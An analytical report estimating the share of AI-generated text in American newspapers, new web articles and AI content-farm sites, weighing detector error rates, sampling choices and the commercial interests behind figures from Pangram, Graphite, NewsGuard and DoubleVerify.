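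To measure how common AI-generated quotations are, the University of Maryland researchers ran long quotations through Pangram separately. Among articles with a quotation long enough to test, 3.4% of the human-written ones contained an AI-generated quotation, compared with 23.9% of those with AI use. Human-written articles still accounted for 973 of the 1,376 articles with an AI-generated quotation, because they are much more numerous.

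Newspapers could get whole articles of AI text from press releases. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports a Pangram analysis of PR Newswire, the largest American distributor of press releases. In June 2026, 48% of its releases contained AI-generated text, up from about a quarter a year earlier, when the audit began. A small paper that prints an AI-generated release unchanged adds to the count of AI articles even if nobody in its newsroom uses AI.

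Newspapers also share articles with one another. Pangram labelled 3.1% of exact copies AI-generated, but 14.3% of near copies. AP was the largest source of repeated articles, and the rate for exact copies is low partly because newspapers print AP stories word for word. Some near copies may be articles that newspapers rewrote with a language model.

The evidence that writers themselves used AI is more direct for ten reporters. The researchers chose reporters who had published before ChatGPT and had at least three flagged articles in 2025, then collected more than 20,000 of their articles. AI use rose from almost nothing before 2023 to 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. One reporter used AI in 519 of 576 articles in 2025, or 90%. None of the ten disclosed using AI.

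These reporters are among the heaviest users, so the 40% doesn't apply to journalists in general. But the detector flagged almost none of their older articles, so their natural style probably wasn't setting it off.

### Opinion pages at three national papers

The team collected a separate set of 44,803 opinion pieces that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. AI use in these pieces rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. For summer 2025, the researchers could compare opinion with news from the same papers.

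| Newspaper, June to September 2025 | Opinion pieces with AI use | News articles with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| *The New York Times* | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| All three | 4.6% | 0.7% |

Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to show AI use, although at the *Times* the ratio was only 1.6. In both groups, about 86% of the flagged articles were mixed. Pangram flagged 4.6% of that summer's opinion pieces but labelled only about 0.6% AI-generated. The other flagged pieces could include a politician's own draft that an assistant had polished with a chatbot.

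Most flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The papers' veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. Occasional contributors work outside the newsroom and its rules. Some have staff who draft for them, so a flag may not mean the named author used AI. AI use in opinion pieces about the economy and business rose especially fast, to about 14 times its earlier level.

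Pangram flagged 5 of 4,344 opinion pieces from 2022, or 0.12%, even counting those it labeled mixed. Most of the 4,344 predate ChatGPT, so the detector's false positive rate on this kind of writing can't be much higher than that. Errors at this rate would also make the contrast between opinion and news look too small, since subtracting 0.12 points from both rates raises the ratio from 6.4 to about 7.5.

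CJR reported in August 2026 that writers for several publications, including *The New York Times* and *Fortune*, had admitted over the previous year to using AI. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that people credit the Pangram detector with exposing AI use at the *Times* and the *Journal*.

### Forty-one faulty articles against five

The researchers checked claims in 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles against outside sources. One article said that 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the source gave 19%. The same article called Donald Trump a former president in 2025, a mistake that a language model trained on older text could easily make. Another quoted officials at a public meeting, but most of the quotations weren't in the transcript. A third, about the history of the newspaper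 that published it, said the paper came out in print five days a week, when it came out twice a week.

They found such errors in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones, which gives the ratio of 8.2 in Russell and colleagues' abstract. The ratio is imprecise because only five human-written articles had errors, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 3.4 to 20. Reviewers who know how an article is labeled may also search harder for mistakes in the ones labeled AI-generated.

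The sample left out mixed articles, so the 41% applies only to the 5.2% of newspaper articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, not to the full 9.1%. If both samples are typical, human-written articles would still account for most of the errors in print. Of every 1,000 newspaper articles, about 21 of the 52 AI-generated ones would be faulty, compared with about 45 of the 909 human-written ones.

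The paper doesn't mention matching the two groups by topic or newspaper. AI-generated articles might contain more errors simply because they cover harder subjects or appear in less careful newspapers.

If the samples were random, differences in topic can't explain much of the gap. Weather articles are the most likely to use AI, but they would make up only about 4% of the AI-generated articles. Even if every forecast were wrong, forecasts would account for about 4 of the 41. Science and technology articles would make up only about 3% of the AI group, though that is about three times their share of the human group.

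Differences between newspapers are harder to dismiss, because some papers publish no AI articles and a few publish almost only AI articles. The *Argonaut*, one of the audited papers, was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters. Suppose that careless papers make errors in 60% of their articles and careful ones in 3%, whether AI or a person writes them. To produce the observed error rates of 41% for AI-generated articles and 5% for human-written ones, the careless papers would have to publish two-thirds of all AI-generated articles but only 3.5% of the human-written ones. About half of their output would then be AI-generated.

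That is possible, but only if these papers also get most of their human-written articles wrong. It seems more likely that carelessness explains part of the gap and AI writing much of the rest. A better test would compare AI-generated and human-written articles from the same newspaper or the same reporter. The collection of articles by ten reporters would be a good place to start.

### Five disclosures in a hundred

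The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated articles, each from a different newspaper, for any notice that AI had been involved. Five had one, all of them environmental stories such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. According to the notice on one Advance weather story, generative AI produced a draft from National Weather Service information. Tobitt quotes a similar notice on PennLive, another Advance site, which adds that staff reviewed and edited the story.

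Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI. Seven allowed it if journalists disclosed it and checked the text, but two of these published the sampled article without a disclosure. The other two, the *New York Post* and the student-run *Michigan Daily*, prohibited AI writing. A single flag is weak evidence that either broke its policy, but only one or two of the 100 flags should be wrong at Pangram's usual false positive rate.

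Sampling one article per newspaper works well for estimating how many papers disclose AI use, but less well for estimating the share of AI articles that carry a notice, because a publisher with hundreds of labelled weather stories counts no more than a paper with one unlabelled feature. Advance's automated weather alerts alone appear 404 times among the audit's repeated articles. The share of AI articles with a notice could therefore be above 5%, but probably only for weather.

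With disclosure this rare, counting AI notices, as Chainstory did, would be almost useless for measuring AI use in American newspapers. If the true share of AI articles were 9% and 5% of them carried a notice, the count would put the share below 0.5%. Daniel Trielli, a Maryland journalism professor who didn't co-write the paper, said in Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that journalists owe the public as much transparency as they can give.

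### How far to trust the 9%

Four of the first version's seven authors worked for Pangram, including Spero, its chief executive, and Emi, its chief technology officer. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people think AI writing is common and its product is reliable. This is a good reason to look for outside evidence, such as the independent tests of Pangram's error rates and the comparison with its competitor GPTZero.

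Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and half human-written. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. GPTZero matched 490 of the 500 human labels but only 392 of the 500 AI labels, or 78.4%.

The 108 articles that only Pangram flagged as AI-generated could be Pangram's false positives or GPTZero's misses. The researchers suspect that the detectors treat partly AI-written text differently. Independent tests have found very few false positives from Pangram on news, so I expect most of the 108 to contain at least some AI writing.

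The disagreement matters less for the national estimate than for individual articles. If GPTZero had labelled the whole collection and behaved as it did in this test, it would have flagged 78.4% of the articles Pangram labelled AI-generated (5.2% of the collection) and 2% of those Pangram labelled human-written (90.9%), which together make up 5.9% of all articles. It would also have flagged some of the 3.9% that Pangram labelled mixed, bringing the total to between 5.9% and about 9.8%. A different detector could therefore lower the 9.1% estimate by about a third or raise it slightly.

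The choice of newspapers is a bigger source of uncertainty. Three-quarters of the addresses in the directory were unreachable or had no active feed. Papers without a working feed may be short of staff, which could make them more likely to use AI, or they may be too old-fashioned to use it. Each article counts equally, so papers that list more stories have more influence on the result.

The 9% figure measures the supply of articles. The largest papers have the most readers and use AI the least, so the share of newspaper reading that involves AI text is probably below 9%. Some of the AI-generated articles also appeared in print, where readers can't paste text into a detector.

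### Two earlier counts

In *Machine-Made Media*, the first large study of AI writing in the news, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained a detector and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the machine-generated share rose from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites and from 0.39% to 2.22% on sites that other researchers had labelled as misinformation sources.

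Those levels are too close to the detector's error rate to mean much on their own. Hanley and Durumeric set the detector to flag about 1% of human-written articles, so errors alone could produce most of the mainstream figure. They rightly focus on the increase, which was largest on the least popular sites. ChatGPT's release made no clear difference on the big mainstream sites.

The mainstream articles flagged as machine-generated were largely about finance and business. One example is a Reuters paragraph on the day's movements in American share indexes, a kind of report that many news organisations were already automating. Much of the 0.88% flagged on mainstream sites in January 2022 may therefore have been template-based writing or formulaic human prose. The misinformation sites used machine-generated articles for a wider range of subjects, including the war in Ukraine and Covid-19.

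Hanley and Durumeric also searched for phrases that ChatGPT produces when it refuses a request, such as "as an AI language model". They found 570 articles with such phrases on 280 sites, and almost none from early 2022. Some of these were probably articles about ChatGPT, since *Forbes* and the technology site *The Register* were among the sites with the most matches. The rest were presumably published without anyone reading them first.

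Their mainstream figure of 1.39% is best compared with the 5.2% that Russell and colleagues labelled AI-generated, because neither figure is meant to include articles that AI only helped with. The difference suggests considerable growth in two years, but the studies used different detectors and sampled different kinds of sites, so the figures don't establish a fourfold rise.

*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. About 16,800 were opinion pieces from 25 national, local and college publications in the United States, Britain and Canada. The rest came from American local newspapers, radio and television. The researchers counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it, which reduces false positives but misses more AI text.

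In local opinion sections, the AI-generated share rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. It rose almost ninefold in college papers and much less at major outlets. The resulting share could still be small. If the detectors had wrongly flagged 0.2% of articles before ChatGPT, a tenfold increase would bring the total to 2%. The local result also depends on only 1,352 opinion pieces from 2023 and 2024, so a few dozen flags could produce it. Still, local papers show more AI use than major ones in both this study and the Maryland audit, even though the two teams used different detectors.

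Ansari and colleagues also noticed that some of the flagged radio and broadcast items looked like templates, such as weather forecasts and subscription notices. At least two of the three detectors had labelled this text AI-generated, though software may have written it without a language model. None of the three was Pangram, so this doesn't show how the Maryland audit treated template-based stories.

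### Since the summer of 2025

The Maryland figures describe a single summer, and newspapers may have changed their habits in the more than a year since then. The researchers track this on a public dashboard. According to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), in June 2026 they added articles published up to June 12, increased the opinion collection to 53,138 pieces and re-scored everything with Pangram 3.3. They also released the data and replaced every byline with an alias, a sensible precaution because wrongly flagging an article as AI-generated could damage its writer's reputation.

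The log doesn't include a new national share. A higher share wouldn't necessarily mean that newspapers were using more AI, because a newer version of Pangram may detect text that the old one missed. Re-scoring the 2025 articles partly solves this problem, since the same detector now labels both years. But if many of the 1,528 feeds have closed or changed since 2025, a fair comparison would have to use only the newspapers that appear in both periods.

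## New articles on the open web: the Graphite samples

Newspapers publish only a small part of what appears online. To measure the rest, the marketing agency Graphite took random samples of articles from the open web. It published a first count in October 2025 and a second in May 2026, along with a study of the articles that Google and chatbots show people.

### From a web archive to a verdict

Both counts draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived publicly accessible web pages since 2008. About once a month, its software saves copies of the pages it finds. Axios reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. Anyone can download it for free, including companies that train language models.

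Graphite picked addresses from the archive at random and kept a page only if it was in English, had at least 100 words and had a publication date within the study period. The page's code also had to contain article markup, which labels the type of page for search engines, and Graphite's own classifier had to classify the page as an article or a listicle (an article in the form of a list).

Graphite's first count, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used only one detector, supplied by the company Surfer. Graphite split each article into 500-word pieces, ran the detector on each piece, and called the article AI-generated if the detector classified more than half of its text as AI. The text Graphite first distributed, preserved in KION's *More articles are now created by AI than humans*, gives the sample as 65,000 articles. Graphite's own page now gives 43,000, with no explanation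 for the change. The percentages are the same in both versions.

The second count covers 55,400 articles dated from January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite ran Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks on all of them, calculated the quarterly AI share from each detector, and averaged the three results. With Copyleaks, Graphite calls an article "primarily AI-generated" if the detector attributes more of the text to AI than to people. It applies the same test with Pangram but counts AI-assisted text as AI. GPTZero labels each article as a whole, and Graphite counts both "AI" and "mixed" as AI.

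These rules can classify the same article differently. Suppose Harrow Tools posts a 1,000-word guide to drills, of which 400 words look AI-written. The guide counts as human-written under the Pangram and Copyleaks rules, but as AI-written if GPTZero labels it mixed. GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles mixed, so counting them all as human-written would lower the three-detector average by two or three points.

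### Half of new articles since early 2025

Articles generated mainly by AI made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 48% after two years. The share was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite describes AI articles as overtaking human ones in late 2025 and then falling back, but the sample is too small to show this. If the articles dated after ChatGPT's release are spread evenly over time, there are about 3,000 per quarter, which gives each quarterly figure a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. The five quarterly figures are best read as a steady AI share of about half.

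The first study, which reported the crossover in its title, dated it a year earlier, to November 2024. That result depended on the detector Surfer, which labeled 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. With that error rate, Surfer would report an AI share of about 51.8% when the true share was exactly half, so a narrow lead for AI could come entirely from mislabeled human articles. Graphite now marks the first study as superseded.

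### Why the newer estimate is 3.3 points lower

The AI share is on average 3.3 percentage points lower in the second count than in the first because the three new detectors flag fewer articles than Surfer did. Graphite attributes the difference to averaging three detectors instead of relying on one, but averaging doesn't lower a figure by itself.

Fewer false positives probably account for at least half of the drop. The three new detectors wrongly flag about 1.7% of older articles on average, compared with 4.2% for Surfer. In a quarter with no AI writing, Surfer would therefore show an AI share 2.5 points higher than the new detectors would. When half of the articles are AI-written, the gap shrinks to about 1.5 points because there are fewer human articles to mislabel. The rest of the drop may come from partly AI-written articles, which each detector classifies differently.

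AI articles that detectors miss have little effect on this comparison. For the first count, Graphite had GPT-4o write 6,009 test articles, and Surfer missed 0.6% of them. For the second, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 each from short summaries of older articles. The average miss rate ranged from 0.07% for GPTZero to 1.97% for Copyleaks. Both tests used plain prompts, which produce the text that detectors catch most easily.

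### Why this isn't a share of news

Graphite's sample mixes news with blog posts, product guides and marketing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* lists "news articles, blog posts and listicles" together, and Graphite publishes no separate figure for news. A university newsletter, UTS (2026), nevertheless described the first sample as 65,000 "news articles".

Requiring article markup probably biases the sample towards AI writing. Site owners add it largely for search engines, and owners who want search traffic have the most reason to publish cheap articles in bulk. Requiring a date also excludes most of the web, since few pages have one in their code.

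In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite's figure for new articles at that time was about half. Dolezal and colleagues took English pages from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each. Their sample was not limited to articles, which may explain much of the difference.

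Like other samples from Common Crawl, Graphite's sample misses many paywalled news sites, and it counts every page once, no matter how many people read it. The newspaper audit, which started from a list of newspapers, found AI use in only 9% of articles.

### What Google and chatbots show

For its companion study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms across ten categories in June 2025. It kept the English articles and listicles and classified them with Surfer's detector. It also turned 100 terms from each category into questions and recorded the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, cited.

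AI had generated 14% of the articles in Google's results, 7% of those ranked first on Google, and 18% of those that each chatbot cited. For each search term that returned both AI-generated and human-written articles, Graphite also picked one of each at random. The human-written article tended to rank higher, by more than chance could explain.

Correcting for Surfer's false positives lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% for first place to about 3%. For news searches, Surfer rated 4.7% of the articles as more than 90% AI, which is so close to its error rate that the true share could be near zero.

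If the pattern holds, people who find articles through Google see far fewer AI articles than the supply figure suggests. But even a small share of AI-written results can show up in many searches. If each of ten results had an independent 10% chance of being AI-written, about 65% of searches would return at least one AI-written article.

A more serious weakness in comparing 14% of results with half of new articles is that the two figures cover different periods. Graphite's supply figure covers articles from a single quarter, while Google's results include pages from before ChatGPT, and the published method has no date filter to remove them.

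| Results older than ChatGPT (hypothetical) | AI share of all results | AI share of newer results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% |
| Half | 14% | 28% |
| 72% | 14% | 50% |

In the last row, new AI articles do as well as new human ones. It seems unlikely that 72% of the results were that old, but any substantial share would explain part of the gap. Age could also affect the ranking test, because older pages have had more time to collect links. The site's reputation could affect it too, and Graphite warns that many hidden factors influence rank.

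Evidence from Bing also casts doubt on a general penalty. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025 and looked for sites whose text was mostly machine-generated. These sites made up 13.6% of those it could classify, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one in the top ten results. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Google may be stricter, and how-to questions aren't news, but Graphite's result doesn't apply to every search engine.

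Readers also find articles through social media, newsletters and advertisements, which neither study covers, and an article can appear in search results without anyone clicking on it. Another reason for caution is that Graphite, a search marketing agency, benefits when clients believe that cheap AI articles fail.

### Where the 90% forecast came from

Before these counts, the best-known figure was a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. People usually attribute it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, but Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, credits the figure to unnamed experts and cites *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by Nina Schick.

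Schick was repeating other people's estimates, which were mostly about video. In *We need to talk about data*, an article for accountants, Schick reported that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and said this might be "an ambitious estimate". In an April 2021 interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the same 90% figure was for audiovisual content by the end of the decade, and Schick called it a "punchy stat".

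| Version | What it covers | Share | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick | Online video | 90% | Within five to seven years |
| Schick, interviewed by Wiblin and Harris | Online audiovisual content | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| Europol | Online content | As much as 90% | 2026 |
| Axios | Online content | 90% | 2026 |
| UTS | Material on the internet | 92% | No year |

The year 2026 probably comes from adding five to seven years to the book's publication date. The timing was imprecise from the start, since *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), a February 2021 interview with Schick, mentions both that range and an expert's estimate of three to five years.

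Europol's version dropped the restriction to video, and Axios dropped the words "as much as". Europol also defined synthetic media as anything AI had generated or manipulated, which could include a photograph with an automatic filter. Graphite counted written articles, so its data can't be used to test a forecast about video. The data do show that the broader forecast was far too high for text, since AI's share of new articles was about half in early 2026 and its share of all web pages was lower.

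### Why the share stopped rising

Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest in AI articles after seeing how poorly they did in search. The companion study gives this some support, but a loss of interest should make the share of AI articles fall, as it did on Seeking Alpha after the ban. For the share to stay level, new users of AI would have to replace those who gave up. AI articles are also so cheap that a publisher may profit from them even with few readers. Google doesn't penalise AI writing as such; a spokesperson told Axios that not all content created with AI counts as spam.

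A second possibility is that the share kept rising but detectors missed the extra AI text, as happens with weaker detectors. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is. Among sites first archived in the first half of 2025, it classed 25.0% as mostly machine-generated, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The figure then dipped, and the researchers suspected that newer language models were escaping detection. When they built test sites with nine models from 2026, Binoculars missed every site made by five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

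Graphite's detectors are harder to evade. Pangram caught all 660 blog posts that He and Govindan tested from a new AI website builder whose output had evaded Binoculars. If the true share of AI articles was 60% by early 2026, Graphite's detectors would have had to miss about 18% of them to keep the measured share at half. If the true share was 90%, they would have had to miss about 45%. Miss rates that high occur when a model imitates a particular writer or rewords a human text, but few bulk publishers are likely to take that trouble.

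Bestvater and colleagues at Pew provide a partial check that doesn't need a detector. They counted features typical of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2025 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 6.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Words that AI models tend to use, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", rose only from 24.8 to 26.0, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became slightly rarer. The rise in em dashes could mean that AI text was still spreading, but since the other features changed little, it may only mean that newer models use more dashes.

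The third explanation is saturation, meaning that most publishers who want AI to write their articles already use it, and the rest have reasons not to. He and Govindan's results fit this fairly well. They found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a service for sale, behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-generated sites in their Common Crawl sample and 59.9% of the others. Personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-generated. If commercial publishers adopted AI quickly and other writers mostly didn't, the overall share of machine-generated articles would level off between the two groups' rates.

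If AI's share of new articles levels off, its share of all web pages can keep rising, though growth should slow. Suppose new pages replace a random fifth of all pages each year, and half of the new ones are AI-written. If AI's share of all pages is 10%, it will rise by 8 points over the next year (a fifth of the gap between 10% and 50%). If its share is 30%, it will rise by only 4 points.

Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth sped up. On English-only pages, the AI share grew by 6.7 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 10.8 points a year from then until August 2026. Part of the difference arises because few new pages were AI-written in early 2023, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Site owners may also be replacing old text with AI text, or using AI more on pages that Graphite's filters exclude. He and Govindan found many machine-generated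 sites belonging to plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, whose service pages would not count as articles. AI writing could therefore have levelled off in the articles Graphite counts while still spreading elsewhere on the web.

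## Counting AI content farms: site lists and advertising data

Graphite's samples can be used to estimate how many new articles AI writes, but not how many come from sites that nobody edits. The most quoted running count of these AI content farms is by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard had found 49 by May 2023 and 3,006 by March 2026. A French journalist had found about 15,000 in French alone by July 2026.

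### NewsGuard's four criteria

Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker, list four criteria that a site must meet:

- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- The site's name, layout or other features could lead an average reader to assume that people write it.
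- The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

*Fortune*'s AI-assisted section would not qualify, because editors check the drafts and the magazine tells readers it uses AI. Other cases are harder to judge, since NewsGuard gives no figure for "substantial".

It is also unclear whether NewsGuard still applies the criterion on human oversight. When the company launched a detection service for advertisers and technology companies on 12 March 2026, its announcement listed only the other three criteria (NewsGuard, 2026). The tracker still listed all four on 17 March.

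Dropping that criterion could bring in some ordinary newspapers. A local paper that has undisclosed AI text in a fifth of its articles, and an editor who checks everything, could count as a farm under the three remaining criteria but not under all four. Such papers may not be rare, since Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers seldom disclose AI writing.

### From error messages to Pangram scans

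*Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) describes how NewsGuard found the first 49 sites. Its analysts searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring platform for phrases that chatbots often produce, such as "my cutoff date in September 2021". One site, CountyLocalNews.com, had published a headline that began "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt". The analysts then looked for similar phrases elsewhere on each site and ran some of its articles through GPTZero.

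Several of the sites had names that suggested business news, including Biz Breaking News, Daily Business Post and Market News Reports. NewsGuard emailed the 29 sites that gave contact details, and two confirmed that they had used AI. Another, ScoopEarth, wrote after publication to deny using it.

Such messages are good evidence of unedited AI text, but searching for them finds only careless sites. An owner can evade the search with a script that deletes any article containing "as an AI language model". All 49 sites had published at least one error message because that was how NewsGuard found them, so the messages may be much less common on AI content farms in general.

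In the system NewsGuard announced in March 2026, Pangram's detector flags sites with a substantial portion of AI text, and analysts then review the results. This can catch a farm even if it has removed every error message. The analysts can remove false positives, but reviewing flagged sites doesn't reveal the farms that Pangram missed.

### How much of the growth is better searching

*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gives a count from November 2024, when NewsGuard called the sites "unreliable AI-generated news sites". The latest figure comes from *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), an article for the World Editors Forum, an association of news editors.

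| Date | Sites found | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | about 60 |
| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | about 120 |
| 15 July 2026 | 3,749 | about 180 |

In March 2026 NewsGuard said the number of sites was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that rate it should have reached between 4,200 and 5,000 by mid-July. Growth may have slowed, or the figure of 3,749 may have been out of date when Jordaan quoted it. If it dated from mid-May, the increase since March would be about 370 a month, within NewsGuard's range.

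At least some of the early growth in NewsGuard's count came from better searching. MediaPost reported that the count more than doubled within two weeks of the first report. The number of farms is unlikely to have grown that fast, so NewsGuard was probably finding sites that already existed. It has also found farms in more languages, from seven in the first report to 16 now, and some of the sites in the added languages may be old.

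NewsGuard's published count depends on how many farms exist and what share of them it finds. If the number of farms rose from 10,000 to 15,000 in a year and the share NewsGuard found rose from 15% to 20%, its count would double from 1,500 to 3,000, even though the number of farms grew by only half.

Searching can also make growth look too slow. As owners learned to remove error messages, the original method would have found a smaller share of new farms each year. Pangram could then find the missed sites within a few months, which might explain part of the 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard could largely settle the question by publishing the date each site first posted AI text. Much of the growth is probably real, since He and Govindan found a steep rise in the share of new sites that are mostly machine-generated. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* notes that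 NewsGuard has said the true number is probably much higher than its count.

NewsGuard's total may also include sites that have closed. NewsGuard describes it as the sites identified "to date" and doesn't explain whether it removes those that have shut down. If 400 farms opened every month and each closed after a year, about 4,800 would be open at any time after the first year, but a count that kept the closed ones would reach 9,600 after two years and keep rising. A single operator can account for a large share of the total. In March 2026, 358 of the 3,006 sites, or 12%, belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers.

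### The French list

Jean-Marc Manach is an investigative journalist at Next, a French technology news site. In early 2024 Google Alerts, which emails people about new pages on a chosen subject, began sending him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Jordaan reports that Manach had identified about 75 AI-generated sites by May 2024 and 1,000 by February 2025. Press Gazette put the total at more than 4,000 in July 2025, and a year later it was over 15,000. Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) gives a total of about 20,000 by November 2026. Le Fil IA is an openly automated site, and this article is an AI summary of one by Next.

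Manach doesn't use AI detectors because he thinks they make too many errors of both kinds. He mainly looks at information about the site:

- how many articles each author publishes, at what hours, and whether the author exists
- which company the site's legal notice names, and whether it is a real media company
- which other sites have the same owner in WHOIS, the public register of domain names, or use the same advertising account

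He also reads the articles for signs of AI writing, such as heavy formatting and lists of frequently asked questions. None of these signs proves much alone, so he looks for several together.

### Why one country's list can be longer

In July 2026 the French list was four times as long as NewsGuard's latest count and five times as long as its March count, although NewsGuard covers 16 languages. One reason is Next's broader definition. GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l'IA* (2025), a press release from a French association of online publishers, defines the sites as those with content written wholly or partly by generative AI, and doesn't require evidence that nobody checks the articles. Later descriptions of the list refer more narrowly to sites that are mostly AI-generated.

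Manach's method also finds sites in groups. Searching for an error message turns up one site at a time, but an owner's name or advertising account can lead to all of that owner's other sites. Fewer than 300 operators launched more than 75% of the sites he has found. For the 15,000 in French, that would be at least 37 sites each on average. Some operators control more than 10,000 sites, built to improve the rankings of other pages in search engines and chatbots, and many of these sites may have almost no human readers. If Manach counted every site in one network of that size, it would make up two-thirds of the list.

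Finally, Manach has looked much harder in French than in other languages. Besides the 15,000 French sites, he has found about 1,500 in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish. English has far more readers and advertisers than French, so his lower English total probably reflects where he searched.

Wrongly listed sites seem unlikely to explain much of the difference. Next offers a free browser extension that warns people when they open a listed site. The extension's developers said in a reply on Mozilla's *Alerte sur les sites GenAI* page that they check reported errors and add wrongly flagged domains to an exceptions list. That list then had only 34 entries, although readers can't report mistakes on sites they never visit.

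Comparing the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many farms both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up again in the next:

> estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B / sites on both lists

Suppose NewsGuard had found 300 farms in French, and 240 of them were among Next's 15,000. The estimate would be 300 × 15,000 / 240, or 18,750 French farms. The formula assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other farm to be on the other. Both lists probably favour prominent sites, which would make the estimate too low. The two organisations would also have to use the same definition of a content farm. Neither appears to have published a comparison of the lists, and NewsGuard asks anyone who wants its full list to contact the company.

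### Ad requests from "slop" pages

Advertising data can show whether the sites get any traffic. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, published figures from DoubleVerify, which checks where advertisers' ads appear. Monthly ad requests from pages of "slop", or low-quality AI-generated content, rose about 4.5-fold, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The GEO in the title is the practice of writing pages so that chatbots will recommend them.

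An ad request is a message sent to an advertising system to fill an empty space when someone opens a page. A page with five spaces usually produces at least five requests, and some pages send more while the reader stays. A request doesn't mean that an advertiser bought the space, that anyone saw the ad, or even that the visitor was a person, since bots can open pages too.

Axios doesn't give the total number of ad requests that DoubleVerify recorded in September, which is needed to work out what share the 834 million from slop pages represents. The share would be 0.8% if the total was 100 billion and 0.08% if it was a trillion. Comparing September with January also requires the January total. DoubleVerify would record more requests from slop pages if it gained clients or got better at recognising slop, even if those pages had no more visitors.

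DoubleVerify also found that the number of slop sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while their traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by more than a fifth, so a count of sites would overstate the growth in traffic.

Many of these pages may not be news. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that DoubleVerify found and named AutoBait. Its sites showed slideshows with attention-grabbing photos and headlines, and the operators had left their AI prompts visible in the code. Such sites could send millions of ad requests without publishing any news.

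NewsGuard, Pangram and DoubleVerify, the companies behind these figures, all benefit if AI content farms seem numerous and fast-growing. NewsGuard licenses its data to advertisers, who can use it to avoid farms when they buy space through platforms such as The Trade Desk. Pangram supplies the detector, and DoubleVerify earns its money by checking ads. GESTE also has an interest, because its members compete with the French sites for readers and advertising. These interests do not make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to want the full lists and totals.

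### From a list of sites to a share of reading

NewsGuard's database covers more than 35,000 news and information sources. Dividing 3,006 by 35,000 gives 8.6%, which is close to Russell and colleagues' 9% for newspaper articles, but only by coincidence. The 8.6% depends on how NewsGuard built its database, because NewsGuard searched for farms but chooses ordinary sites for rating largely by how much engagement they get.

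O'Connor goes further and puts the odds at "better than 50-50" that a site claiming to cover local news is fake. That figure counts a farm with ten visitors a day the same as a city's main newspaper, so even if it is right about sites, it doesn't measure the chance that a local story someone reads is fake.

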